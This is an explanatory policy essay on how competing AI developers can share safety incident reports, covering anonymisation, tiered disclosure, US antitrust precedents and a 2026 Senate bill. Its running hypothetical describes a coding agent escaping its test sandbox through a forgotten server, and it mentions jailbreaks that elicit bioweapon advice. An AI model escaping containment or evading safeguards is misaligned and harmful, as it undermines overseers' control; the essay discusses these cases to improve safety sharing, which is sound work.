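Removing a company's name from a report may not hide which company it came from. Suppose a report describes a large unreleased model that escaped during a test of a coding agent in March. If only three of six developers have a model that large, two of those three are building coding agents, and only one of the two was testing in March, anyone who follows the industry can identify the source.

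A yes-or-no detail that is true of half the candidates cuts the list in half. Three such details can identify one of six developers, but 13 wouldn't be enough to pick out one of the nearly 12,000 aviation reports NASA receives in a month.

Analysts often want the same details that identify a source. Trout and colleagues recommend that an incident record include the underlying model, the product version, whether the system had been released, and the dates when the incident began and ended. Leaving out the model's name doesn't hide the source much, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A member of the pool can also narrow the list by ruling itself out, and a wrong guess can damage an innocent company.

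Other developers may not need to know an incident's date, the model's size or the product. If a model escapes its sandbox at Company A, Company B can check its own sandboxes for the same weaknesses without those details.

Anonymity is likely to work better for reports of failed safeguards than for warnings about new dangerous capabilities, because the source of a capability warning is much harder to disguise. If the warning is that a model can now design a dangerous virus, people will suspect whichever company is ahead.

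The organisers could also hold a report until they have several similar ones, then publish them together. Or they could accept reports from contractors, cloud providers and companies that build products on others' models, which would lengthen the list of possible sources. Waiting is risky if the problem is urgent, though, and a larger membership means more people who might leak information.

### Who can be trusted with the full report?

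Somebody has to read the full report to remove the details. A neutral third party can do this, but it has to keep what it reads secret. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a security company cut ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, in 2003 and accused it of passing the company's findings to outsiders, including possible competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. A collection of reports on unfixed AI flaws would be at least as attractive to steal.

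Insurers are another candidate, because they already investigate losses at many companies. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice data on anaesthesia and used it to improve practices, contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. Cyber insurers, however, kept their data to themselves for years before several large ones formed CyberAcuView in 2021 to analyse it together.

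AI insurers might find pooling easier. Trout and colleagues argue that data about AI goes out of date within months, so insurers gain less by hoarding it. They also note that much of it, such as how often a model invents facts, is no use to attackers.

But insurers mostly hear about losses, and Company A's escape caused none that it could claim for. Lawsuits can also take years to resolve, by which time the model involved may be obsolete. Trout and colleagues, whose report was led by an AI insurance company, acknowledge that some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. This is one reason they want the law to require disclosure of severe incidents.

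### Different versions for different readers

A pool doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to give advice on biological weapons. It could prepare three versions of the warning:

1. The public learns that a type of disguised request defeated a safeguard, and whether the developer has fixed the problem.
2. Other developers, including smaller ones, learn why the disguise worked and get a harmless example for testing their own models.
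3. A few vetted specialists at companies with vulnerable models get the working prompts.

Preparing separate versions of safety information allows more sharing than labeling it under the Traffic Light Protocol, because a smaller developer still gets something useful when the original is too dangerous to send.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to give a wider group access to tools that are too sensitive to publish. Its list of publications includes a March 2025 brief on "reporting tiers" for biological safety tests. The Forum warns in its May 2026 brief that information may not reach the people who most need it if nobody has the job of receiving it. Each tier therefore needs a list of named recipients.

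The main danger is that a company will call embarrassing information hazardous and put it in the most secret tier. An outside reviewer could check these decisions, and each restriction could expire unless somebody gives a reason to renew it.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check whether members act on lessons that are kept confidential. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), written for the Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, calls the details of the Frontier Model Forum agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

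Secrecy also wastes researchers' time. According to the essay on safety hoarding, outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat finished work or ignore an obvious problem because they assume a company is already working on it. Smaller developers have the same difficulty with fewer staff.

The essay also considers whether secrecy might help by forcing each company to build its own safety team and so understand its safeguards better. Gordon and colleagues' model, in which firms spend less on security when they share information, gives this some support. But a company can develop its own expertise and still warn others about an open server, and it is wasteful to train staff by making each developer discover the same danger separately.

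### Protecting the source while publishing the lesson

These designs allow different amounts of outside scrutiny:

| Design | What it protects | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | Names, secrets and attack details | Almost nothing | Members can ignore warnings unseen |
| Members only, with an outside auditor | The same | The auditor's findings on whether members acted | The auditor needs full access and real independence |
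| Lesson published at once without its source | The company's name, if the details don't give it away | Whether the lesson makes sense | Nobody can ask the company what it changed |
| Full account published after a delay | Trade secrets and flaws until they are out of date | The causes and the company's response | The public learns late |

Delaying publication works well against some risks. Publishing a flaw does less harm once developers have fixed it, although people who have downloaded an open model may never install the fix. Trade secrets also lose value quickly. The essay on safety hoarding cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If six months is long enough to protect strategic research, it should be long enough for an account of a badly configured server.

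A delay offers much less protection against lawsuits, because a victim may still be able to sue a year later. Knowing that its name will eventually be published could also discourage a company from reporting.

For near misses, the best arrangement is probably to send the lesson to other developers within days, publish it once they have had time to act, and never publish the company's name. An auditor who knows the name could check that the company fixed the problem. If an incident harms outsiders, they should be able to find out who was responsible, so the company should be named even if its internal analysis stays privileged.

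## What does antitrust law allow competing AI developers to share?

US antitrust law probably lets AI developers warn each other about jailbreaks, attackers and failed safeguards, but it probably doesn't let them agree to delay a model, even for safety. Public debate often confuses the two, partly because a bill now before Congress would permit both.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since 1911, the Supreme Court has read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would cover most business deals. For example, a bakery that promises all its bread to one shop restrains trade, since it can't sell that bread to another.

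Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between two or more parties, so it doesn't cover Google deciding on its own to hold back a model. It does apply if Google and OpenAI promise each other to hold back their models, and an informal understanding can count as a promise.

Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Judges won't consider evidence that the prices were fair or the motive was good, because such agreements almost always hurt customers. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years.

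Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Suppose Companies A and B build a shared test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and a customer sues them. The customer must first show that the arrangement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices. If the customer does, the companies must show that it also helps competition, perhaps by producing better models than either could build alone. The customer can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Most cases fail at the first step, and this one probably would too, because a shared test doesn't make either company's product worse or more expensive.

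Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $5, the damages would be $150 million. A court could order one participant to pay all of it, and that participant would have no right to make the others pay their share. A company's lawyers have to consider this risk even when they think they would win.

### When information alone breaks the law

Rivals can break antitrust law just by exchanging information. In the 1960s, makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States asked each other what they had last charged a particular customer. A company that answered expected the same help in return. The companies hadn't agreed to charge any particular price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). About 18 companies sold 90% of the boxes, and knowing each other's prices had kept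 prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

The Court had earlier allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and past sales through their trade association, which were less useful for matching a rival's next offer. In 1978, it confirmed that even exchanging price information isn't automatically illegal, so judges must consider the exchange's likely effect.

Sending information through a middleman doesn't necessarily make the exchange lawful. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil companies of holding down pay by exchanging detailed salary data, which a consultant helped them compile. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it. The appeals court considered, among other things, how recent and specific the data were and whether they were public.

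On these tests, a typical safety warning looks fairly harmless. If Company A tells Company B that a forgotten server let an agent out of its sandbox, B learns nothing about what A will charge or when it will release its next product. The small number of leading developers is less reassuring, because with so few competitors, even an occasional hint about a rival's plans can affect what everyone else does.

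### Safety was no excuse for the engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge couldn't compare prices. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public.

In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defence. It held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so only Congress, not a judge, could excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself was harmful. The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether price competition made bridges less safe.

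AI developers who defended a joint delay by arguing that racing each other is dangerous would be making almost the same argument. They might well be right about the danger, but that wouldn't help them much in court.

The ruling doesn't stop engineers from telling each other why bridges collapse. It also allows safety standards, which can help customers compare products. But courts have reason to be wary of standards that rivals write together. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic lost 394 to 390. The steel companies said plastic conduit was a fire hazard, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from antitrust liability.

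### Carmakers that cooperated to do less

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four main US carmakers and their trade association over smog. The government alleged that the companies had used their joint research programme on pollution controls, which had run since the 1950s, to avoid competing, although it looked like cooperation the public would want. They shared patents without charging each other, so none of them had much to gain from inventing a better device first. They also allegedly agreed that nobody would install or publicise a device before the others were ready.

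The government alleged that the companies had agreed to try to delay exhaust controls until the 1967 models. In 1964, California approved devices made by independent suppliers. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement, a court order called a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about them. It also required the companies to license their patents to others for free. Because there was no trial, the case doesn't prove that the companies did everything the government alleged, but it shows how joint research can slow safety work. A pool of AI safety knowledge could do the same if its members agreed that nobody would adopt a new safeguard before the rest.

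The European Union dealt with a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group made diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more of the fluid between refills. For over five years, the companies coordinated tank sizes and refill distances at technical meetings. The European Commission found that this removed each company's uncertainty about whether a rival would clean its exhaust better than the law required.

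The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on using technology that all three had and that could do better than the legal limits. The Commission did not allege price-fixing. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission also told the carmakers that it did not object to their standardising the opening through which drivers add the fluid, discussing quality standards for it, or jointly developing a software platform for controlling the dose. For AI developers, this suggests that sharing the design of a filter is legally much safer than agreeing how strong everyone's filter will be. A common minimum standard is also less risky if every company remains free to exceed it.

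### Six exchanges, from a jailbreak to a delay

The table gives a rough rating of six exchanges under US law, assuming that a few leading developers make them in private.

| What developers exchange | Legal risk | Why | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Low | It helps a rival fix a flaw and reveals nothing about prices or plans | Agreeing to wait before fixing it |
| An account used by attackers | Low to moderate | It helps each company search its own records | Agreeing to ban the same customers, which could be a boycott |
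| Evaluation results | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Results for an unreleased model show what a rival will soon be able to sell | Adding details of planned products |
| A safeguard design | Low to moderate | It can improve everyone's products | Agreeing that nobody will use a better one |
| Release dates | High | Each company can slow down if it knows its rivals aren't ready | Discussing how to respond to each other's dates |
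| An agreement to delay a model | Very high | It limits output, and safety is no defence in itself | Including most of the leading developers |

Most of these exchanges become risky when the companies move from sharing facts to deciding together how to respond. Suppose Company A tells Company B that 500 accounts are asking its model suspicious questions about malware. B can search its own records and close any accounts that break its rules. But if the two companies agree to ban everyone on a joint list, a customer listed by mistake may be unable to find another provider and could sue both.

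A developer can often warn others of a danger without sharing its model's full test results. An outside body could also collect results from several developers and tell all of them which dangers to test for. This should reduce the legal risk, although the oil companies' case shows that using an outside body isn't enough if the information shared still reveals too much.

Release dates are hard to disguise, and sharing them privately can weaken competition. Suppose Company A privately tells Company B that it has found a safety problem and won't release its model before October. B had planned to release a similar model in July at a low price, to get ahead of A. B can now wait or charge more, even though neither company proposed an agreement. Announcing the delay publicly would carry less antitrust risk, because customers could use the information too.

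### A lawsuit over a public conversation

Companies can still be sued over what they say in public, though. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

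The subscribers may find it hardest to prove that the companies had an agreement. Four executives can all think that AI is moving too fast without promising each other anything. Courts generally require some evidence that rivals committed to a common plan, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had also privately agreed on how long each would wait.

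Antitrust law usually lets companies ask the government to restrict their industry, even if the restriction would hurt competitors. The subscribers object to companies restricting the industry themselves, not to companies asking the government to do it.

Amodei's essay anticipated this problem and suggested that the government mediate safety discussions between developers or "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said there was no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

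### Does fear of the law explain the silence?

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that antitrust worries meant the Forum's members had to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

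In his written testimony (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026), Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He didn't ask for an exemption, and said he would not advocate particular policies.

Part of the difficulty is that legal review takes time. A researcher who discovers a flaw may want to call someone at a rival company that afternoon, but their own company's lawyers may need to know exactly what they plan to say. Just Security argues that busy researchers may give up instead of asking. Smaller companies have even less time for legal reviews.

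In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines said little that was specific to AI, but they included a safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects conduct if it meets stated conditions, for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers' combined share would almost certainly have been above that limit. The withdrawal may have made lawyers more nervous, but it probably didn't remove a protection that these companies had been relying on.

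The FTC voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, voted against withdrawing them.

In 2026, the two agencies consulted the public on replacing the guidelines. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others that asked the agencies to cover AI security. These organisations don't usually agree about regulation, which makes their shared request more persuasive. A short statement like the one the agencies issued on cyber threats in 2014 would take little effort and might settle the easiest cases.

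Others think developers already have enough room. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give companies different degrees of protection and oversight. At least three formal routes exist:

- A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a **business review letter**, which states whether the department intends to challenge it.
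- It can ask the FTC for an **advisory opinion**, which does much the same.
- Companies doing joint research can notify both agencies under the **National Cooperative Research and Production Act**. Courts must then judge the project under the rule of reason, and anyone who sues successfully over what the companies disclosed gets only their actual losses, not three times as much.

These routes suit a planned programme better than an urgent call. Just Security notes that the first two often take months and the third generally requires a formal contract. But the developers could ask for a letter covering a whole category of exchanges, such as those about jailbreaks and failed test environments, and use it for years. They have had plenty of time to do this since the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but the Forum doesn't appear to have published such a letter.

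Antitrust law probably explains some of the developers' caution, especially about joint action against copiers. It explains their silence about near misses much less well, because sharing those carries little antitrust risk. For example, there is no public sign that antitrust lawyers stopped OpenAI from telling rivals about the irregular activity it noticed in May 2026. Since 2025, the Forum's members have had their lawyers' approval to share information about dangerous capabilities, but the Forum has given no example of a member doing so.

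Companies kept exchanging cybersecurity warnings in 2025 while their legal protection had lapsed, which also suggests that legal risk alone doesn't explain why AI developers hold back. Developers have a reason to blame the law, since that sounds better than admitting they didn't want a competitor to know something. Just Security describes antitrust fears as central but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

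### What the Schiff–Banks bill would protect

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) to settle what competing AI developers may share. The bill builds on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and would also protect some agreements to hold back AI.

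The bill covers six risks, which can arise at any stage from development to release:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health and safety.
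4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Company A's escaped agent would probably fit the fourth, since the bill covers potential harm even if no one gets hurt. In this respect, it is broader than California's SB 53. But many useful safety lessons would fall outside the list. If Company A discovered that its model agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about their medicines, the bill wouldn't protect a warning to Company B, although that warning would carry little antitrust risk anyway.

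For the risks on the list, the bill would protect two kinds of conduct. The first is exchanging information or "assistance", which includes software, data and staff. Company A could lend Company B an engineer to help close the hole in its sandbox. The second is agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI.

Under the bill, companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an "insubstantial part" of what they do could have another purpose. Those that receive information would have to use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. For example, Company B could give Company A's warning to the team that builds its sandboxes and keep it from the people who plan its products.

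If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. But they need the protection only if their conduct would otherwise break antitrust law, so a company that shared an ordinary jailbreak could still argue that it had done nothing illegal.

The purpose test may be hardest to pass for the kind of information sharing that the sponsors talk about most. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill summary from Senator Schiff's office, says that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Stopping such copying protects national security, but it also protects Anthropic's sales. If a jury decided that a company was motivated equally by security and revenue, revenue would be a substantial part of its purpose, and the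 company could lose the protection.

Because of that uncertainty, lawyers would still have a reason to review each exchange and record why the company made it. They would approve more exchanges under the bill, but researchers at rival companies still couldn't talk as freely as colleagues.

### How a joint delay would work

Suppose three developers discover that their newest models can all find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. They agree to wait 60 days before releasing the models so that engineers can fix the flaws. Without the agreement, each might worry that the other two would release first and take its customers.

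Before starting the delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of their plan. The department wouldn't have to approve the plan, and the bill sets no waiting period, so the delay could begin as soon as the notice arrived.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. Even if they proved both, the court could stop the delay if the Attorney General showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. In this example, the Attorney General might argue that power companies need the new models so they can find the flaws themselves, and that Chinese models with the same ability will arrive within a month.

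This is a sensible safeguard, because a delay that reduces one danger can increase another. But it requires the Antitrust Division to judge technical questions about AI, perhaps within days. The Division employs lawyers and economists, so it would need help from people who understand the models.

Just Security gives another case in which a joint delay might be useful. An executive order in June 2026 called for companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. If several developers thought the government needed longer, each might hesitate to offer more time alone for fear of falling behind. They could all agree to wait, but that would look a lot like an illegal limit on output.

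### Two gaps in the text

The bill states that its clause on sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanging information about prices and costs. The clause on delays has no equivalent statement.

Suppose the three developers agree to offer their new models only to customers who pay at least $10,000 a month, because large customers are easier to vet. They could describe this as limiting the release for safety, although it also sets a minimum price. A court might well decide that price was more than an insubstantial part of their purpose. But the companies would have an argument that would not have been available to them under the other clause.

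The second clause may leave out boycotts because an agreement to keep a dangerous model away from certain customers is already close to a boycott, so a complete ban on boycotts might make the clause useless. It is hard to see a similar reason for leaving out price-fixing, and Congress could add a sentence about price-fixing without preventing any real safety delay.

The sponsors' summary doesn't mention this difference, and it makes the safeguards sound stronger than they are. It says price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation stay illegal, without limiting this to information sharing. It also says companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", whereas the bill requires notice only for a delay or another limit on AI.

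The second gap is that the bill doesn't keep the warnings developers send each other secret. It keeps companies' notices to the Justice Department out of public records, along with anything that would reveal their substance, but gives the warnings no such protection. If Company A's escaped agent had harmed someone, that person's lawyers might be able to obtain the warning and use it in court. Developers may worry more about lawsuits like this than about the antitrust suits the bill would protect them from.

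The secrecy also restricts how the lessons can be shared. The department may use a notice "solely" to decide whether to seek an injunction. Taken literally, this restriction would stop it from passing a warning to the government's own AI testing centre, even if the notice described a serious danger that other developers had missed. Customers would also find it harder to challenge a bad agreement. The bill preserves their right to sue over conduct it doesn't protect, but they can't use that right if they don't know about a delay.

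### Who wants an exemption?

The bill looks unlikely to pass. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, with Banks as its only cosponsor, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead the effort in the House. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but that the exemption was dropped in negotiations. S. 5105 doesn't appear to have received a vote since July, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

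The bill's supporters include Google, the only leading AI developer that Senator Schiff's office names, the policy group Encode AI, and Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre. In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association praised the bill for allowing cooperation on dangers such as loss of control "while maintaining strong antitrust protections". Supporters also wrote the article in Just Security. They had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and backs the bill.

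Three days after Amodei's essay in September, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that this was his personal opinion, but he leads one of the two agencies that would write any guidance. The Trump administration has since called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

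Two Republican senators were just as hostile. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the companies' position "just lunacy" and suggested that anyone about to destroy the world should stop (quoted from Politico in Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let a few of the most powerful companies in history collude. Hawley sits on the Judiciary Committee, which has the bill.

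Critics outside government have similar suspicions. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until the government takes charge.

Antitrust experts are less hostile to cooperation, but most of those who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The most common view was that the rule of reason can handle genuine safety work and that guidance would help. One said that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors, as the steel companies did. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if courts start excusing harm to competition for safety's sake, companies will ask them to consider other social goals too. Only one of the quoted experts seemed open to an exemption.

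The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, doesn't name these experts or say how many replied. It also asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would object to protecting the exchange of warnings.

Much of the other opposition, including from Ferguson, Cruz and Hawley, was likewise a response to proposals for rivals to coordinate, most prominently on a slowdown. Their objections apply much less to a clause that lets one developer tell another about a vulnerability in its sandbox. Congress could pass that clause alone, including its ban on price-fixing, and add protection for the warnings.

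The case for allowing joint delays is stronger than the critics admit, because a careful developer can lose customers by waiting. But a private agreement is an awkward solution, because the companies that make it choose which risks justify a delay and how long it lasts, and they may be tempted to suit their own schedules. If Congress instead required every developer of a sufficiently capable model to give the government 60 days to test it, the companies wouldn't need to agree on a delay.
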